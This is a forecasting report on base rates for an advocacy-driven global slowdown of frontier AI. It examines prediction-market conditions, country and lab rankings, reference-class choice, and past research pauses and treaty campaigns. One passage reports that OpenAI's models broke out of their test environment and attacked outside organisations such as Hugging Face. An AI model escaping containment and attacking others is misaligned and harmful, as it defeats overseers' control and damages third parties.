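# Base rates for a coordinated global slowdown of frontier AI won by safety advocacy

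## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Their models write software, prove mathematical results and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies also increasingly rely on these models for AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better models that then do the same.

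The AI safety community consists of the researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff who work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including engineered pandemics and models that escape human control. They disagree about tactics. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay defending public campaigning, describes a fairly common view within the community that a mass movement is not clearly useful. Still, many members think frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Since the signers of a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, some have pressed companies and governments to slow down. Forecasters now try to estimate the chance that this pressure will produce a coordinated slowdown across companies and countries by the end of 2027. One public prediction market has a question on this, and this report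 uses its conditions as the main definition of yes.

### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A slowdown is a measurable drop in the speed at which frontier capabilities advance. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a certain size, and a moratorium is a pause that covers a whole field or industry. A pause does not always cause a slowdown, because a lab that stops one training run for a month can move its staff and chips to another run and lose no speed. A lab can also slow down without stopping anything, for instance by using more of its computing power for safety tests.

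Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. The term spread in the AI industry with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed within about a day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the text. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also leave open when the tools should be used.

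Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find the term "pacing" vague and offer a narrower definition. They define it as identifying which automated AI research activities pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies reasons to move people and computing power from those activities into spreading existing AI through the economy or into research that would make further automation safer. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall.

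Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more concrete version in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under this proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss, often expressed as "perplexity", measures how well a raw model compresses text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

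### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases, known as the reference class, in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. The family could judge the promise by studying the plan and the delivery dates, or they could ask twenty neighbours whether their new kitchens were finished on time. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, and if five were finished on time, the base rate is 25%. The family can then raise that estimate if the builder has a good reputation or lower it if the house has old wiring.

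Forecasters begin with the record because a plan includes only the steps its maker thought of. The neighbours' kitchens ran late for reasons no plan listed, such as a sick plumber or a cracked worktop, and the record includes those delays without anyone having to foresee their causes. People who start from the details tend to settle on a persuasive story and then correct it too little. The details about AI in 2026 are unusually vivid, and some make a slowdown seem more likely while others make it seem less likely.

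The method's weak point is the choice of class. If the family counts only this builder's last four kitchens, and three of those finished on time, the rate jumps to 75% but rests on much less evidence. Choosing a class is harder for AI because nobody has yet slowed frontier AI worldwide. The cases have to come from other technologies, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones are comparable.

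### The conditions for yes

The market question closes on 31 December 2027. A yes requires a "significant global slowdown" of frontier AI by that date, and it must be one that the AI safety community "successfully advocates for and achieves". At least two of these conditions must hold:

- **Agreement:** at least three of the top five AI-producing countries sign a formal international agreement to limit or pause certain types of AI development.
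- **Labs:** at least three of the top five AI labs publicly commit to significant voluntary slowdowns and carry them out.
- **Regulation:** at least three of the top five countries put substantial regulatory barriers to rapid AI development into effect.

Whichever pair of conditions is met, the slowdown must also be explicitly connected to AI safety concerns and be a material change from the previous pace. In August 2025 the question's author added the words "of the top 5" to the regulation condition and linked a Stanford ranking for picking the countries. The most recent edition at the time of resolution, or a similar report, will determine which countries count.

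If the three conditions were independent and each had the same chance *p*, the chance that at least two would hold, as the two-of-three rule requires, would be 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at 20%, purely for illustration, that gives 10.4%. But the conditions are not independent, since countries that sign a treaty usually pass laws to carry it out. If all three always held or failed together, the chance would be 20%.

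### Who the top five are

The author's link leads to *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) about its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The tool scores 36 countries on indicators such as research papers, private investment and patents. The United States, China and the United Kingdom came first to third that year, and the United Arab Emirates came fifth. India came fourth, according to HAI's press release, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*.

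*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced that list and extended the data through 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the resulting scores. The question's author specified no ranking for labs. One possible measure is the number of notable models each lab released in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) takes from the research group Epoch AI.

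| Rank | Countries, 2024 edition | Countries, 2025 edition (score) | Labs, by notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States (78.60) | OpenAI (20) |
| 2 | China | China (36.95) | Google (14) |
| 3 | United Kingdom | India (21.59) | Alibaba (11) |
| 4 | India | South Korea (17.24) | Anthropic (7) |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates | United Kingdom (16.64) | xAI (5) |

The top two countries are secure, but fewer than five points separate India from the United Kingdom, so the other three places could change. According to AI Spectrum India, the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* cut the number of scoring indicators from 42 to 23. This seems to have affected the rankings considerably. Outlook Business reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 and the United Kingdom from sixth, but the earlier edition, using 2023 data, ranked India fourth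 and the United Kingdom third. Users can also change the tool's weights, so a resolver has to assume the default settings. Stanford plans another update by the end of 2026.

The fifth lab is just as open to dispute, because xAI released five notable models and DeepSeek and Meta each released four. Ranking labs by capability could also give a different order from ranking them by number of releases. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic belong near the top on either measure, and those three alone could satisfy the labs condition.

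### Could it resolve yes without the United States or China?

Read literally, the agreement and regulation conditions could both be met without the United States or China if India, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed an agreement to limit some type of AI development and passed strict domestic laws. Of the ten possible groups of three among the five countries, this is the only one that includes neither the United States nor China, and only three include both.

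The answer would probably still be no, because the question requires a material change in pace. Stanford counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, eight from South Korea and one from the United Kingdom. India, third in the vibrancy ranking, does not appear in the chart of these counts. Strict laws in South Korea, the United Kingdom and India would not affect most frontier development unless they barred foreign companies from those markets on a scale that changed what the companies built.

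A more likely route to yes involves American companies but neither the American nor the Chinese government. Four of the five labs in the table are American, so any three include at least two American ones. The question could resolve yes if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed down together and three other governments signed an agreement.

The wording could also exclude important agreements and laws. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter, suggested in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that a coordination mechanism could begin with only the United States and China. A treaty between those two would fail the agreement condition without a third signatory from the list, and laws in those two alone would fail the regulation condition. The EU's AI Act doesn't count toward the regulation condition under the 2025 ranking either, because no EU member is in the top five.

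### What "significant" and "material" leave open

The question sets no numerical threshold for "significant" or "slowdown". In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. The pause was voluntary and made for safety reasons, but whether it was "significant" depends on which parts stopped and for how long. A generous resolver could count OpenAI as one of the three labs, but "slowdown" suggests something longer than a response to one incident.

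"Material" is easier to define, at least in principle. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate the effect of a cap on perplexity. Among models of equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Progress from later training would therefore continue under a cap, which could at most roughly halve the overall speed. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to the leading labs' closed models. A halving would surely count as material if anyone could demonstrate it, but that is hard because, as Kaplan remarks, labs rarely publish the data.

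The baseline is a bigger problem than the size of the change. The comparison is with the *previous* pace, but supporters of pacing mostly fear a *future* acceleration. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year and automated research would push that to 20. If labs agreed to hold the rate at 10, progress would be half what it would otherwise have been, but no slower than the year before. The market could therefore resolve no even if pacing did everything its supporters hope for. The previous pace is also in dispute. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's recent models appear to be on a steeper trend by the company's own figures, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

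### Does advocacy have to be the cause?

"Successfully advocates for and achieves" implies that advocacy must cause the slowdown, but the author's only test is an explicit connection to safety concerns, which depends on the reasons people give. That test would exclude a ban on new data centres that lawmakers passed to hold down electricity bills, even if the ban slowed AI research. A slowdown prompted by an accident rather than by advocacy could still pass, as OpenAI's partial pause after the breakout could.

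The answer depends heavily on who counts as part of the AI safety community. Signers of the pacing letter include Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If people like them count, a lab's decision to slow down can itself be a success for advocacy, and causation is hardly in question. If only outside campaigners count, their influence is very difficult to prove, since executives seldom credit protesters for their decisions. A workable rule is to answer yes if advocates publicly asked for the restraint beforehand and those who adopted it gave safety as a reason. Attribution, meaning how much of the outcome was due to advocacy rather than accidents, costs or rivalry, can then be judged separately.

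### Stricter and looser versions

Some advocates want far more than the market question requires. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* aims to halt frontier development globally until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group doesn't expect any company or country to pause alone, so it wants a treaty. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" rather than a halt. AI companies would disclose everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

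The main gap in the market's conditions is that they don't require verification. Three labs could announce a slowdown and appear to carry it out, and the question could resolve yes on their word. The labs seem to want more than that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no lab can risk slowing down alone, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the labs want government-backed rules that can confirm a slowdown is happening and bind every company at once.

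On the loosest reading, any joint delay would count, such as two labs agreeing to hold back their next models by a month. Other markets can resolve yes on even less. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* resolves yes if at least one of four named labs pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts a single large company's delayed product release if the company names safety as the main reason. OpenAI's partial pause seems to qualify under Solflare's wording. Under the main market question, it counts as at most one of the three labs that one of the conditions requires, and it falls well short of PauseAI's global halt.

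## Choosing which past cases to count

Nobody keeps a complete register of attempts to slow a technology, so a forecaster has to assemble a list. Starting with famous bans will lead them to conclude that advocacy often works, while starting with electricity and the printing press will lead them to conclude that nothing can hold a technology back. To limit this bias, the forecaster should decide what counts as one case, then look for campaigns that failed, and then write down the rules for success before applying them.

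### What counts as one case

A single case could be a technology, a movement or a year of campaigning. Opposition to nuclear power is one case if each technology counts as a case, a dozen or more if each national movement does, and several hundred if each year of each national campaign does. The choice also changes the success rate. A campaign that wins in its twentieth year has a success rate of 100% if the campaign is one case and 5% if each year is a case.

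The yearly figure is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event occurs if it has not occurred yet. It suits a question with a deadline, but it requires a start and end date for every campaign, and failed campaigns rarely announce that they have given up. Movements are hard to count as single cases because they pursue many goals at once. An environmental group, for example, can win on one chemical while losing on coal.

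The most workable unit for this question is one organised effort to restrain one technology, followed for five years from the first organised public call. AI campaigners will have had almost that long between the open letter of March 2023 and the market question's deadline. Each case should also cover the technology worldwide, because counting "nuclear power in Germany" would mean picking a country because its campaign won and leaving out France, which kept building.

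### Finding the failures

People remember successful campaigns more easily than failed ones. Suppose that eight of 40 campaigns to restrain a technology succeeded, a rate of 20%. A researcher who works from memory and well-known books might find seven of the eight successes but only eight of the 32 failures. The resulting list of 15 would give a rate of 47%, even if the researcher described every case on it correctly.

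Scholars of social movements have the same problem. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, points out that successful campaigns attract many detailed studies and failed ones very few. Comparative research on anti-nuclear movements repeatedly focuses on France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. This can also hide successes, since Kolb notes that researchers have neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where campaigners stopped nuclear power before anyone built a plant. To correct for this, Kolb compared 18 countries, including ones with weak movements.

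*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) shows how large the bias may be. It reviews 45 articles from leading sociology journals, published between 2001 and 2009, which analysed 54 movements or movement organisations. All but four of the 54 (93%) had at least one positive effect on a political outcome, though an effect can be small. Of the 54, 31 belonged to five large American movement families, such as labour and civil rights. For the three most prominent families, 12.5% of the analyses found weak influence or none, while 43% of the analyses of all the others found weak, no or negative influence. Smaller movements therefore seem to do worse, and scholars study them less. The AI safety community is tiny compared with the American labour movement, so the 43% figure is more relevant to it.

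A forecaster can best avoid counting only successful campaigns by collecting open letters, calls for moratoria and treaty proposals, then checking what happened to each. This brings in campaigns that a list of bans would miss, such as the one for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Two existing collections

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has gathered cases in which people passed up a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. By October 2023, the list in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained three cases that the group had investigated:

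- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power would save some countries $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

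The group listed another 11 cases as plausible but had not investigated them. They range from fracking and nanotechnology to airships and dietary restrictions.

The collection is good evidence that people sometimes hold back from a technology despite very large incentives to pursue it. It can't provide a rate, because the group brainstorms, asks around and chooses promising examples of restraint, which leaves out technologies that people went ahead and built. A case can also be included without any campaigners being involved. For example, ethics committees were responsible for much of the restraint on challenge trials.

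It is also unclear how tempting the technologies were. AI Impacts' biggest reservation in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that nobody knows who could have captured the value, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A vaccine maker, for example, would not have earned most of the benefit of ending the pandemic a month sooner. AI companies can charge for what their models do, so restraint costs them more.

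The cases in Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) come closer to what the question needs, because they had to involve protest or public advocacy as well as restraint. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them, how much commercial and strategic value they had, and why people wanted to restrain them. One consideration was whether the technology had already had a "warning shot", an event that demonstrated its dangers. Harrison chose six technologies: solar geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) organisms and CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in aerosols and refrigerators.

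Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, whose book *The Coming Wave* compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press. Restraints on such technologies always end eventually. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both had to adopt the technologies they had resisted. Harrison first answers that a delay is still a restraint. This is right for a question that closes in 2027, since even a two-year delay could be enough for a yes.

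Harrison's second answer is that individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, while a handful of rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. That is a fair reason to leave electricity out, but it doesn't make restraint more likely, since rich companies and rival governments may be harder to stop than tinkerers. The comparison is also out of date, because the commercial pressure behind AI is far stronger now than when Harrison was writing, when OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

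Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The collection's exclusions are a more serious problem for a base rate. Harrison left out Project Plowshare, an American programme to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, partly because rising costs and poor commercial prospects did more to end it than protest did. Excluding a case because advocacy mattered little makes advocacy look more effective than it is. Harrison found that protest had at least some influence in all six technologies included, so the collection is evidence that protest can work, but it can't be used to estimate how often protest succeeds.

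### How often social movements win

A random sample avoids this problem. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson randomly selected 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged established interests in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Fuller (2005) reports in *What Works?* that 49% of them won most or all of the new advantages they sought. With only 53 groups, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is about 36% to 62%.

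The true uncertainty is wider. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) collects other scholars' criticisms of the study. One is that the cases were not independent, because one group's success could depend on another's fate. Another is that a large proportion of the groups were trade unions. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and concluded that a group's tactics and organisation had no effect on its success, while national crises were crucial. If Goldstone is right, the 49% partly reflects how many crises the United States had in those years.

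Gamson's figure would transfer poorly to AI even if it had no flaws. One outcome Gamson measured was whether opponents came to accept a group as a legitimate representative, as an employer does when it recognises a union. One employer can grant that alone and can estimate the cost. A slowdown needs several companies in rival countries to give up gains together, and each would profit if the others complied and it did not. Gamson also counted advantages won during a challenge or in its aftermath, with no five-year limit.

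The type of demand matters as well. Fuller notes that groups trying to displace their opponents did worse than groups trying to change what their opponents did. Asking a lab for more safety tests is an attempt to change what it does, but a long halt to frontier training would take away its main business, which is closer to displacing it. Amenta and colleagues add that movements have the most trouble with military matters and with policies where a lot of money or political power is at stake. Frontier AI involves all of these. The 49% is therefore probably much too high for a global slowdown.

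The best-known success rates for protest come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compiled a dataset, described in the Harvard Gazette, of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or liberate a territory between 1900 and 2006. According to Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

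The same research produced the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has withstood a movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. An organiser interviewed for Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called it "kind of a golden rule" among activists. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) cautions that the figure describes past movements and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. A movement in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed despite mobilising more than 6% of the population, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

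The dataset may also be biased towards remembered successes. According to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argued that the dataset omitted failed nonviolent uprisings. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since expanded it and corrected errors.

The climate group Extinction Rebellion based its strategy partly on the rule. In *Social movements and the misuse of research*, Matthews (2020), a member of the group, objects that the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocrats and do not apply to policy campaigns in liberal democracies. The objection is even stronger for AI, because a ruler has to fall only once, in one country, while a slowdown has to hold month after month in several countries, against companies that would profit from breaking it.

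### The coding sheet

Since no general rate fits, the forecaster has to code cases that involve technology. Almost everyone who does this already knows how the famous cases ended, so they can easily stretch a definition to include a favourite example. Written rules let readers see when this has happened.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the technology valuable and moving fast? | Yes if companies, governments or scientists expected large gains from it and its capabilities or use were growing quickly when the campaign began. |
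| Did organised advocacy come first? | Yes if an identifiable group publicly asked for the restraint before anyone adopted it. |
| Were the leading actors bound? | "Most" if a law, treaty or kept promise restrained the actors who together did most of the leading work. Otherwise "at least one" or "none". |
| Did work measurably slow? | Yes if a count of experiments, tests, plants or products fell, or grew more slowly than before. |
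| How many years passed? | Count from the first organised public call to the date the restraint took effect. |
| How much is owed to advocacy? | "High" if the restraint would probably not have come within the five years without it. "Low" if accidents, costs, rivalry or technical failure would probably have produced it anyway. "Medium" in between. |

A case is a strict success if advocacy preceded a restraint that bound the leading actors and measurably slowed a valuable, fast-moving technology within five years. It needs a "yes" on the first, second and fourth questions, "most" on the third, and five years or less on the fifth. A case is a loose success if advocacy preceded a real restraint on at least one leading actor within five years. The technology need not have been valuable or fast-moving, and no evidence of an overall slowdown is required. The restraint must have stopped or limited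 something the actor was doing or planning to do, so a statement of principles is not enough.

Strict success more closely matches a yes on the market question. Loose success is more like a single lab pausing part of its work, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Neither definition uses the last question on the sheet, which covers attribution, so a forecaster can discount for that later without recoding every case.

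German nuclear power shows why the rule about dates has to come first. In Harrison's account, the government announced a moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then approved a phase-out. A coder who counts from Fukushima would record a quick win, but activists had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and counting from then gives a wait of more than 30 years. The rule is to count from the first organised call.

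### The 19 cases

The list has six research pauses, seven treaties that advocates sought and six campaigns against civilian technologies. A case qualifies based on what advocates asked for, whether or not they got it.

| Type | Technology | What advocates wanted | First organised call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pause | Recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms | A halt to the riskiest experiments | 1970s |
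| Research pause | Human reproductive cloning | No attempts to clone a person | 1990s |
| Research pause | Bird flu altered to spread between mammals | A halt to the experiments | 2010s |
| Research pause | Other gain-of-function work, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them | A halt until a review of the risks | 2010s |
| Research pause | Heritable genome editing | No babies from edited embryos | 2010s |
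| Research pause | Mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image molecules | No attempts to create them | 2020s |
| Treaty | Nuclear weapons tests | An end to testing | 1950s |
| Treaty | Biological weapons | A ban on making and keeping them | 1960s |
| Treaty | CFCs | Limits, then a phase-out | 1970s |
| Treaty | New nuclear weapons | A freeze on testing, production and deployment | 1980s |
| Treaty | Blinding laser weapons | A ban before armies used them | 1990s |
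| Treaty | Anti-personnel landmines | A complete ban | 1990s |
| Treaty | Autonomous weapons | A ban on weapons that select targets without human control | 2010s |
| Civilian campaign | Supersonic airliners | Cancellation | 1960s |
| Civilian campaign | Nuclear power | No new plants and the closure of old ones | 1970s |
| Civilian campaign | GM crops | A stop to planting and approvals | 1990s |
| Civilian campaign | Nanotechnology | A moratorium | 2000s |
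| Civilian campaign | Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments | Cancellation | 2010s |
| Civilian campaign | Facial recognition | An end to police use and sales to police | 2010s |

The two kinds of pathogen research involved many of the same scientists and arguments, so they are not fully independent. A cautious forecaster could merge them and count 18 cases. The five years for mirror bacteria have not run out, so if no restraint has taken effect, the right code is "open", not "failure".

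The list omits restraints that nobody campaigned for, such as the end of Operation Popeye, in which the US military tried to lengthen the monsoon over North Vietnamese supply routes. Harrison notes that the operation stopped two days after a journalist exposed it, with no record of large protests. The list also omits fossil fuels, because climate campaigners mostly want to replace an established energy system, not slow a new technology, and the 2023 call for an AI pause, because its outcome is what is being forecast.

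Other omissions are harder to defend. The list begins in the 1950s, so it omits atomic scientists' failed push after the Second World War for international control of nuclear energy. It also omits a protest movement in Kazakhstan that, by Harrison's account, forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Including them would add one failure and probably one loose success. Harrison also cites a study of 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. If each counted as a case, they would far outnumber the other 19, and nearly all the additions would be systems that someone had already stopped.

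The largest gap is campaigns that left too few records for anyone to list them. A few may have been quiet successes like the ones Kolb found in Denmark and Ireland, but most were probably open letters and petitions that changed nothing. A rate based on these 19 cases is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

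## Research pauses started by scientists

Scientists have rarely stopped their own work because of its dangers. In January 2012, flu researchers suspended some bird flu experiments. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and reported only one earlier American example, a pause on some recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. Supporters of an AI pause often treat the 1970s pause as a precedent.

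### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer and phoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to join DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

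The academy set up a committee under Berg. In a letter published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them:

- **Type 1:** giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry.
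- **Type 2:** linking DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

The eleven signers asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

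The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the pause but everyone observed it. Grace agrees, relying largely on Berg's later account. But nobody was responsible for inspecting laboratories, so the evidence shows only that no breach came to light. Cobb (2025) adds in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that Soviet delegates to the 1975 meeting were involved in it.

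That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work go ahead if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. Scientists would continue to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of culture where the product might be harmful. Participants backed the recommendations overwhelmingly, though Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against them. The broad pause had lasted about seven months, though Grady dates its end to 1976, when the US government issued formal rules.

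Those rules were the NIH guidelines of June 1976, which combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on exit. Biological containment ran from EK1, which used the standard laboratory *E. coli* strain K-12, to EK3. EK2 and EK3 required weakened strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

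The guidelines were mandatory only for NIH-funded research. According to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress proposed tougher measures, including a total moratorium, but none became law. Some states and towns passed their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

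NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 after finding them needlessly strict, and it lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, which freed most of the field from the rules five years after they began. Two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded.

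The pause and the guidelines probably did not delay the field for long. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the pause slowed progress briefly and that common rules then helped the work proceed safely. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry there rather than hindering it.

### Viruses made more transmissible

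In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Biosecurity specialists objected publicly that December, and a US advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. In January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause. The argument went on all year, so none of them resumed as planned (WFDD, 2012). Fouchier had joined reluctantly, and in October he, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued for resuming the work in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012).

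The 40 scientists who had joined the pause declared it over on 23 January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. The pause stopped new experiments, but the journals published both papers on the earlier ones in full before it ended.

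In July 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic pathogens until the risks had been assessed. That October the US government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The decision initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

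The restraints since 2025 have come more from politicians than from scientists. President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and all 40 remain on hold. A White House policy in the summer of 2026 went further, according to the Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). It bars federal funding for seven types of experiment on any pathogen, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Controls on privately funded work would need congressional approval.

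Even scientists who want tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leader of the 2014 campaign, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict.

### Human cloning

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Scientists and ethicists quickly called for a ban on cloning people. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for it and asked private laboratories to hold off. A European treaty banning human cloning opened for signature in January 1998, and Britain banned it by law in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban. Researchers continued to clone animals to produce stem cells and livestock, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has proved that they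 cloned a person.

Few serious scientists wanted to clone a human. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had defects. The plans that were announced came from outsiders such as Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect. In 2001, after a visit from US regulators, Clonaid agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. A year later it claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but no one ever confirmed this.

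### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's DNA makes changes that the resulting child can pass on. The CRISPR technique, introduced in 2012, made such editing far easier. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that Berg helped organise an Asilomar-style meeting on CRISPR in January 2015. That spring, one group of scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on editing human embryos, and another discouraged any attempt to produce babies from edited embryos. In December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

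The norm failed in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. The authorities stopped his work. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium in March 2019, suggesting an initial period of about five years, but governments never adopted one. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Heritable editing is illegal in most countries, Cobb notes, and participants in the latest global summit, in 2023, opposed it. In 2025 three professional bodies asked for a ten-year moratorium, while a Californian start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. The only other known birth is a third child from He Jiankui's experiment.

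### Mirror life

Most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise a bacterium built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make these bacteria and funders not to fund attempts to do so. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. Some signers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

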